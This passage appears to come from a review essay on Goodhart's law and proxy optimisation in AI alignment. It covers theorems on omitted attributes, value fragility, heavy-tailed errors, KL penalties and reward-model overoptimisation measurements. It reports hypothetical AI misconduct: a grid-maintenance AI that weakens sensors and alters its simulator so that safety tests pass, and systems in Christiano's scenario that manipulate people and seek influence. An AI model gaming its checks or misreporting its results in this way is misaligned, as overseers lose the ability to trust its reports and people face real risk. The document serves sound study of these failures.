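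Milli and colleagues also built an alternative timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. What users say they want is a proxy too, and it may leave out the value of hearing from people who disagree.

### Proxy failure in nature and a slow catastrophe

Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024) that Goodhart's law applies in biology as well as in human institutions, and call the general pattern proxy failure. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails. People cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, and some farmed rats. Similarly, peahens that choose mates by their tails can favour ever larger ones, even when the extra size no longer indicates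 a healthier male.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adopts the term and gives an example from universities. A department that counts publications may at first produce more good research, but later it floods journals with variations of the same paper. Other limits often stop such a process before it destroys everything. Predators catch birds whose tails slow them down too much, and a department with a poor reputation loses students and funding. Changing the measure also helps, though people may then learn to exploit the new one.

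Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop RLHF, accepts that failure may be gradual but does not find this reassuring. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Companies use such systems to raise profits, at first by serving customers better and later by manipulating them. People notice some of the problems and pass new rules, but they judge those rules by measures that AI systems can influence. Human judgement gradually loses its influence over events, and there is never a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano also describes a separate danger, that training could produce systems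 that seek influence, which he thinks could end in a sudden breakdown.

Measurable goals have always been easier for economies to pursue, yet most people have become richer and healthier, so Christiano has to explain why the future in his scenario would be different. He argues that machine learning widens the gap in how easily measurable and unmeasurable goals can be pursued, because it needs a measure to train on, whereas people can also work from an understanding of what they want. This describes the systems of 2019 better than it describes present language models, which can use a written description of a goal. But developers still train those models on scores, so his concern remains.

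### Why people may be a poor guide to machines

Those who expect a disaster can accept nearly all of these cases without finding them reassuring. They reply that human institutions fail mildly because people have limited capacity to look for ways to raise a score and usually care about the purpose behind it. The teacher has limited time to work and to think of ways to raise exam results, and she may keep teaching curiosity because she likes her pupils. An AI system may lack both restraints. It could try millions of strategies, and a successful one could spread at once to every copy of the system.

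The multitask model supports part of this reply. A fixed wage works there because the teacher willingly works her first eight hours without extra reward. A system that learned only from a score would do no such unrewarded work, and weakening the reward would not make it do what the score left out. A language model is a less clear case, because it learns a great deal from human writing before anyone rewards it and can already do some useful work that no reward model has scored. The penalty that developers apply for drifting from this starting point works somewhat like a modest bonus, because it limits how far the reward can change the model's behavior. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do unrewarded work, and applying that assumption to a language model would need separate justification.

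Correction also depends on people who do not share the incentive. The Russian plants' auditor approved their figures, but outside researchers exposed the problem by comparing the waste with the plants' past records. If AI systems all trained on similar measures ran the plants, wrote the audits and advised the regulators, fewer people would be able to notice such problems.

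## When leaving something out makes the outcome worse

In the teacher model, the harm from a bonus depended on how much the untested work was worth. Russell's remark about omitted variables covers far more cases. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns that remark into theorems, so we can check when an omission must do harm.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

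In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as safety, freedom and company, and would like more of each. A list of L numbers, s, describes the state of the world, and her utility U(s) rises whenever any of the numbers rises. She can't have everything, because resources are finite. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and she can afford only states that satisfy

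C(s) ≤ 0

Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

She can change the world only through a robot, and she can describe only J of the L attributes to it. The robot's objective is a proxy that rises with each of those J attributes and does not depend on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go, but they assume almost nothing about how it does so.

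They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. Suppose the proxy counts safety but not freedom, and the world has settled with some freedom left. Removing a little of that freedom leaves the proxy unchanged and frees resources, which the robot can use to increase safety and so raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, and the robot would not have stopped there. The same argument works for every unmentioned attribute that is above its floor.

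The proof does not require the robot to be hostile or to misunderstand anyone. It also doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this state may even be the best available, since the gains in safety could outweigh everything else.

### Trading freedom for safety

Neth gives a small example with two attributes, which he calls happiness and beauty. To fit the request for peace, we can rename them safety from violence (x) and freedom to meet other people (y). The new names are only an illustration, as nobody has measured either quantity on such a scale. Total utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

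2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each point of safety takes twice as many resources as the one before. Raising safety from 2 to 3 takes 4 units, and raising it from 3 to 4 takes 8. Freedom works the same way. The best state the resources allow splits them equally between safety and freedom, giving about 3.32 points of each and a total of 6.64.

Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units, and a system then maximises safety alone. The table shows one route it could take.

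| Step | Safety | Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on safety | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up one point of freedom | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up another | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up the last | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the system makes people better off by using idle resources. After that, every gain in safety reduces freedom, and each point of freedom lost adds less safety than the one before. The first point lost adds 0.42 points of safety, and the last adds only 0.08. The system still makes the last trade because even a small gain in safety raises its score, and the lost freedom does not affect it.

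If the world starts with safety and freedom both at 2, for a total of 4, the system still ends with 4.25 of safety and no freedom, but this is now slightly better than the start. By this arithmetic, people who had little safety and little freedom would gain from being confined.

### A feed that maximises revenue and engagement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

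In their simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. The illustrative numbers below are for a feed that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
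| No spare attention left | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly the highest score | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Between the last two rows, the proxy score rises by 0.14 points and the designers lose 1.86. If the system had stopped at 99% of the highest score, the designers would have been no worse off than at the start, so the entire net loss comes from the final 1%.

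The example does not quite fit the theorems it illustrates. The theorems assume that cost always rises with an attribute, but a square rises only while the attribute is above zero. If diversity went negative, reducing it further would use resources instead of freeing them. The system would therefore stop at zero, so utility would still fall, but not below 14.14.

### When the harm has no limit

In Neth's example, freedom cannot fall below zero, which limits the harm to people. If it could fall to −10, with lower numbers standing for worse forms of captivity, the system would reduce it to −10, because each reduction still frees a small amount of resources. Safety would rise from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would fall to −5.68. If freedom could fall to −100, safety would still be about 4.32 and the total would be about −96.

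Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for this kind of unlimited harm. For every utility level u, the states that have utility of at least u and are within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or has utility below u. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this result does not hold.

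The proof extends the earlier argument by starting from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the robot can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it counts. The new state scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore end up in states worth less than u.

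Compactness holds, for example, when the resources each attribute requires and the value it adds do not depend on the levels of the others, every extra unit of an attribute requires at least some fixed amount of resources, and each further unit of resources put into an attribute adds less and less utility, with the gain approaching zero. Under these conditions, increasing any one attribute always reaches a point where the added utility no longer justifies the resources.

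Neth gives a case where compactness fails. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Leaving x out does no harm here. The system reduces x to its minimum, which is exactly what people would have chosen, because giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

### Neth's objections and his replacements

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak to guarantee that anyone ends up worse off. His two-attribute example satisfies it, yet a system that starts from 2 of each attribute still makes the outcome better. The second theorem's alarming result depends on letting the floors be as low as necessary, and real floors may not be that low.

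It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some number u, then every affordable state is worth at least u, and with the floors ignored those states stretch downwards for ever. Neth replaces the total x + y with

1/(1 + e^−(x+y))

which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks all states in the same order. The system still maximises safety and still ends with no freedom, which is still worse than the start at 3 of each, but compactness no longer holds. Surely, Neth argues, a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Utilities without limits also cause trouble in theories of choice under uncertainty.

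He proposes two other conditions, and combines each with the theorem that unmentioned attributes fall to their floors.

| Condition | What has to be true | What follows if a system maximises the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Balance | In every best affordable state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor | It misses the best state |
| Actual Balance | Some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every affordable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than now | It leaves people worse off than now |

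In the two-attribute example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting state because the best state includes 3.32 units of freedom. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. Feasible states without freedom have a value of at most 4.25, which is lower than the value of starting with 3 units of each attribute but higher than the value of starting with 2 of each.

Neth also calculates that maximising safety leaves people 2.40 points worse off than in the best state (6.64 − 4.25, subtracted before rounding). Finding out how to measure freedom and including it in the objective would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.40 points. Compared with doing nothing, maximising safety loses 1.75 points from the better starting point and gains 0.25 from the worse one.

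Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The earlier theorem shows that freedom will fall to its floor, and Actual Balance is the further condition that life with freedom at its floor would be worse than life today. This makes the condition useful, because people can judge whether it holds without any mathematics, by asking whether they would accept losing the omitted thing completely in return for the most that the objective could give them. It also requires only that people can rank states against the present, whereas compactness depends on the numbers assigned to those states.

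Neither condition specifies how long the decline takes. Neth quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. All these results concern a fixed proxy, so people who can replace it as the world changes may avoid the harm.

### Values that are complete but slightly wrong

The forum post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* points out that Yudkowsky's illustrations in *Value is Fragile* each leave out one dimension of value, such as boredom or consciousness. His general claim also covers values that are complete but inaccurate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this second case.

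They imagine developers who train a system, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it optimise the world. They call the system's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation would reduce expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever search method the system used.

Their simplest example is a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and the system controls a switch for each.

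| Switches | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three states out of four, but its one mistake is about the crash. One of the search methods that Cross and colleagues discuss shows how optimisation pressure brings the mistake out. It chooses each state x with probability

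P(x) = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(k·g(y))

where p is the probability before any optimisation, g is the system's value, k is the optimisation pressure, and the sum covers all the states. If all four states start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% with k at 0. It rises to about 31% with k at 1, 70% with k at 10 and over 99% with k at 50.

Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no state as perfect, a test can rule out catastrophic values only if it tolerates no errors. In a world of N states, the dangerous share of errors is 1/N. Two switches have four states, so that share is 25%, but 30 switches have more than a billion states, and one wrong value among them could be enough for catastrophe.

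A catastrophe requires more errors when some states are perfect. If m states have the top value of 1, and people's values are not just all-or-nothing, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, because the system would have to overvalue a terrible state and also undervalue every perfect one. At the junction, if people rated two straight runs at 1 instead of 0.9, the system would need to be wrong about half the states to be catastrophic.

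No test of this kind is strict enough in a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box. Suppose the developers sample states at random and require the system's values to be within a small margin of human values almost every time. Cross and colleagues start with human values and add a spike, as thin as they like, at the worst state, so that the system prefers that state to all others. If the spike covered a millionth of the sampled world, a thousand random tests would have about one chance in a thousand of hitting it. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues found are a real example of the same problem.

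Cross and colleagues also consider a system that cares about every attribute people care about but weighs them differently. Such a system always ends in an efficient state, where no attribute can be increased without reducing another, but that state may still be bad for people. They show that, for any level of human value, mistaken weights can guarantee an outcome at or below that level if and only if some efficient state is at or below it. Their example is a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but ends up serving as many meals as possible and satisfying no one.

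The safety and freedom example shows how large a mistake in the weights has to be before it does harm. A system that counts safety w times as heavily as freedom stops where 2ˣ is w times 2ʸ. At w = 1.5, it stops at 3.58 of safety and 3 of freedom, which is almost as good as the best state. At w = 4, it stops at 4 and 2, which is no worse than the start at 3 of each. Above 4, the outcome is worse than the start, and freedom disappears only when w reaches 19. In this example, including freedom at a quarter of its proper weight is enough to prevent a net loss, which suggests that leaving a value out can be much more dangerous than misjudging its importance.

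### Whether a catastrophic error is likely

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass a test, but they say they have not shown that this is likely. They call the spike unnatural and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to suit people well. Quantifying the danger would require a good theory of which values training tends to produce, and nobody has one.

Suppose a system at the junction mistakenly values one random state above all the others. In three cases out of four there is no crash, and in one of those three the system does exactly what people want. But if nearly every state of the world were a disaster, such a mistake would almost always lead to one.

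Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to make this second case precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by comparing two humanoid robots. One moves its joints at random, falls over and does no harm. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V, set somewhere between the values these two robots achieve.

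They then ask how much a proxy must convey about human values for a highly capable system to stay above the threshold. Under their assumptions, the amount of information in bits is at least

I ≥ D/p

D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

Here ε is slightly more than the value that the robot with the arbitrary objective achieves. Each outcome has an average probability that a capable system could bring it about, taken over the environments the system might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, the designers must in effect supply a long list of acceptable outcomes, because the system may not be able to reach the first ones on the list.

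The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. With V at 0.5 and ε at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is far less than the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger figures. They suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might have to contain millions or billions of outcomes.

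The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other. Human values are not like that, since anyone who knows that imprisoning everyone in France would be terrible can work out that the same is true of Spain. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which a system can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not from one group to another. They argue that p would stay about as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

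That may be true of narrow groups, but a capable system could nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "people go on living roughly as they do now". Then p would be close to 1, and the requirement would drop from 4 billion bits to about 4. So the theorem supports the fragility of value mainly if the system generalises badly from what it has learned about people, and language models have made it harder to defend the assumption that it would.

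Marklund and colleagues also give a more ordinary example of the danger. An AI that maintains the software for a power grid is scored on reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the AI makes the sensors less sensitive, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

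### Applying the theorems to smiles, peace and the planet

All these theorems assume that the system maximises something. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for making several old ideas precise, but he doubts that a maximiser of expected utility is a good model of the AI systems people will build by default. Turner's argument about training is a reason for the same doubt, and no theorem about resources can resolve it. If a system did maximise one of the three measures, how far the theorems applied would depend on the measure.

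The peace example fits the theorems' conditions best, because most freedoms reduce safety somewhat. Most people would also prefer their present lives to perfect safety in solitary confinement, as Actual Balance requires, though someone caught in a massacre might not. But the model assumes that every unmentioned attribute uses up resources, and some hardly do. A telephone call between two confined people endangers neither, so a system that counted violent deaths would have little reason to cut the line. The theorems therefore support a prediction of confinement better than one of complete isolation.

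People do not value smiles for their own sake, but Neth points out that the first theorem still holds for such measures, because it only requires the system's score, not human utility, to rise with whatever the system counts. If people value happiness and the system counts smiles, happiness falls to its minimum. This again assumes that happiness and smiles compete for resources, which they do not while jokes are the way to produce smiles that takes the fewest resources. Even if the system used electrodes to produce smiles, making people miserable would not produce more of them. The system would stop putting resources into happiness, and how miserable people became would depend on what it did with the resources.

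If saving the planet is measured by the number of species lost, the competition is clear, because people occupy land that other species could use. The carbon dioxide version needs a further assumption, that the machine could reach its target sooner or more reliably with the resources people use. Some people would regard a world without humans as the worst possible outcome. Their utility has a lower limit, so the theorem about unlimited harm does not apply to them, but Actual Balance does.

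All three measures also have an end point, which the model leaves out. Nobody can smile for more than 24 hours a day, violent deaths cannot fall below zero, and the carbon target is a fixed concentration. The proof that unmentioned attributes fall to their floors assumes that freed resources can always raise the score slightly. Once a system reaches the end point, the score can't improve, and the system might stop while people still had much of their freedom or happiness. Yudkowsky's reply, from the cauldron example, is that more resources still make the system more certain of staying there. If the system counts that certainty as part of its score, the proof works again. But the gains at that stage are tiny, like the final 1% in the recommendation example, and a system that ignored such small gains would leave people much better off.

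## How far a proxy can be pushed before it fails

The theorems about omitted attributes describe where a system ends up if it raises its proxy as high as it can. Most systems stop earlier, so it also matters how progress towards the goal changes along the way. Extra optimisation may bring a smaller gain than the rise in the proxy score indicates, or it may start to do harm, depending largely on the errors in the proxy.

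### Four ways to lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their simplest setting, someone who cannot observe the goal accepts only states of the world whose proxy score passes a threshold.

Suppose a researcher looks for the happiest people in a city by picking those who smile most. They will probably be happier than average, but they will also be unusually polite, because politeness also makes people smile. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for whatever makes the score differ from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant think it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

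Extremal Goodhart fits the peace example. Among existing countries, a low count of violent deaths may be a fair sign of a decent life. But no country has gone forever without a violent death, and the relation may not hold at that extreme, since a world without violent deaths might be one where everyone lives alone. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, such as a straight line where the true relation curves. Or the relation may change at some point, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change is sharp.

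Both of these can arise when people only choose among existing cases, whereas causal Goodhart arises when somebody intervenes. Happiness causes smiles, so smiles are evidence of happiness, but a machine that produces smiles with electrodes does not change how happy people are. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the marks on a test. They also describe a milder form, in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but each score then becomes a poorer guide to the other.

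In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the measure. The Russian plants did this when they produced extra greenhouse gas to earn credits for destroying it. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India that resembles the rat bounty in Hanoi. Even without a bounty, someone who knows which measure the authorities will use can arrange for the options they prefer to score well.

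### The mild case

The regressional mechanism alone is fairly harmless. Let G be a person's happiness and X everything else that affects how much she smiles, and let her smile score be

M = G + X

Suppose that G and X are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone has a score of m, happiness and error are equally likely to account for it, so on average each supplies half:

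E[G | M = m] = m/2

A person with a score of 4 is therefore expected to be 2 standard deviations happier than average. Taking the score at face value would overestimate their happiness, but a higher score always means more expected happiness. If happiness (G) and error (X) vary by different amounts, the expected share of the score due to happiness is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(X)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

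Expected happiness also keeps rising as the researcher selects from more people. The highest scorer out of 10 has an expected happiness of 1.09, and the highest scorer out of 1,000 has 2.29. If she could observe happiness directly and choose by it, she would get 1.54 and 3.24, so choosing by smiles achieves about 71% of that in both cases.

### Errors with a heavy tail

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean practically never occurs. The distributions of wealth and earthquake size are closer to heavy-tailed.

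Suppose happiness is still normally distributed, but the error has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). This error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is usually smaller than the normally distributed error.

| Smile score | Expected happiness, normal error | Expected happiness, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
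| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better up to a score of about 3. Beyond that, happiness falls back towards the average of 0 while the score keeps rising.

The reason is how a score of 10 is most likely to arise. With normal errors, a happiness of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as average happiness plus an error of 10, because two moderately rare events together are far more likely than one extremely rare event. With the heavy-tailed error, average happiness plus an error of 10 is about 18,000 times as likely as 5 plus 5. An extreme score then nearly always means the measure has gone wrong, for example because a camera is pointed at a poster of a grinning face.

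Happiness stays above average in both columns. This is expected when the error is independent of the goal, because a happier person is then at least as likely as a less happy one to pass any threshold. Picking people above the threshold therefore cannot make the group less happy than a random one. Independent errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection, but selection can do worse than picking at random only if the large errors occur where the goal is low.

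### Weak, strong and infinite forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, define these differences formally. They also write the proxy as the goal plus an error. They keep only the top-scoring share of options and ask how closely score and goal still correlate within it as that share shrinks. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to zero and a strong one if it turns negative. All but one of their theorems assume that the goal and the error are independent.

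With normal distributions, they find only a very weak effect because the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the score stays informative until selection is stricter than about 2 options in 10²².

The strong form appears when the goal has a limited range, say from 0 to 1, and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution whose density falls as x^−β. A large power-law error tends to exceed any threshold by an amount proportional to the threshold. Among options with goal value g that pass a high threshold m, the average score is

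m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With β at 4 and a threshold of 3, the options that pass have an average proxy score of 4.5 if their goal value is 0 and 4 if it is 1. The worse options average higher because they need larger errors to pass, and larger errors overshoot the threshold by more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case, as selection gets stricter, the expected goal value first rises, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would be with no selection. So by "harmful" they mean worse than moderate selection, not worse than no selection.

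If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal's tail is heavier, the highest-scoring options really are outstanding, and the proxy works better as selection tightens.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule from the limited-range case. If goal and proxy have correlation ρ, keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That share is 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and still 14% at 0.99. By this rule, much ordinary selection, such as most university admissions, would be too strict, but the rule doesn't hold in general. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the goal starts to fall only when selection is stricter than about one in four million.

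Their remaining theorem drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the error has the same variance and an average of zero at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Selecting for the highest scores can then drive the expected value of the goal down without limit, and checking the error's average and spread would not reveal the problem.

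El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the designers' estimate of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The candidate with the highest estimate scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence, but it shows that an estimate may correlate fairly well with the truth overall and still be a poor guide to the true value of the top-ranked candidate.

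### When the error depends on the goal

Assuming independence is convenient, but the assumption is often false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it in two cases. The paper also changes the definitions to focus mainly on the expected value of the goal, whereas the 2024 paper defined the weak and strong forms by correlation.

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang: among the top scores | Majka and El-Mhamdi: as the score rises |
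|---|---|---|
| None | Not defined separately | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Not used | The correlation fades, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The correlation goes to zero | The expected goal stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation turns negative | The expected goal falls to its minimum |
| Infinite | The expected goal falls without limit | Not used |

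In the first case, goal and error are normal but may be correlated. If the goal has variance a, the error variance b and the two have covariance c (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), the expected goal at high scores is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. The factor in front of m is then always positive, so the goal keeps rising with the score, and they class the result as benign. Without that assumption the factor can be negative, but then the goal would fall from the start as the score rose, and the designers would have no reason to choose that proxy.

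The outcome is worse in the second case, where the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors occur mainly when it is close to zero. As the score m rises, the expected goal shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where b now measures how light the error's tail is. At a score of 10, that factor is 1/100 with b at 3 and 1/10,000 with b at 5. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse here, contrary to the usual rule, because an error of a given size then occurs only when the goal is even lower. Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to make a point about dependence between the goal and the error, and it doesn't show how often real measures behave this way.

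The three requests are more like this second case than like independent errors. Smiling has an upper limit and so no heavy tail, but no joke keeps anyone smiling all night, so only methods like electrodes can reach the highest scores. Similarly, a country can greatly reduce violent deaths by ordinary means, but perhaps only confinement removes the last few. In both examples, the gap between score and goal is largest where the score is best. Whether a system reaches those scores depends on how far it searches and what constrains it.

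### Why a penalty for change may not help

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the original model usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new model P and the original model Q assign to each output:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

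Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can fail to keep out answers that the reward model overrates. If the rewards for the original model's outputs have a heavy tail, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It does this by behaving almost exactly like the original and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous reward.

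Suppose the original model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³. A new model that does so with probability 10/t gains at least about 10 in average reward. When t is 1,000, the new model exceeds t 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15. When t is a million, the divergence is about 0.0003. If the original model's reward instead had a light tail, with a probability of e^−t of exceeding t, the divergence for the same gain would be about 10 at either value of t.

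If the enormous rewards are errors and true usefulness has a light tail, the new model is hardly more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, because the theorem describes a model that has learned nothing useful rather than one that does great damage.

They also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the best model arbitrarily useful. The result depends on independence. In their counterexample, usefulness is standard normal, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on middling ones. When the score threshold is strict enough, nearly all the answers that pass are middling ones with large errors, and average usefulness returns to zero.

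To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. So these two reward models don't seem to have the dangerous tail, although Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

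The theorem also shows only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence. They are more worried about setups that cap the divergence, because a model at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare errors larger.

### The measurements of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising against a proxy in real language models. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers, all at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.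 Finally, they optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection takes n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no explicit penalty on KL divergence. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise.

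Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model, and β here is not the strength of a penalty. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Gold score | Peak at d = | Back to its starting level at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α/β |
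| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

With best-of-n, the whole gain disappears at twice the distance of its peak, and with reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. A best-of-n run that overshoots the peak by 20% loses only 4% of the maximum gain, and a reinforcement learning run loses about 2%. In this experiment, overoptimisation does reverse the gain, but gradually, so developers who could see the gold score would have ample time to stop.

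Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the fear that a more capable system must exploit a given reward model sooner, though it comes from only two model sizes.

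Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. Regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold score fall, as the m/2 formula shows. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism. As training continues, the answers look less and less like those the proxy learned from, and a rule such as "longer answers are better" stops being true. The researchers did not expect that their models could manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

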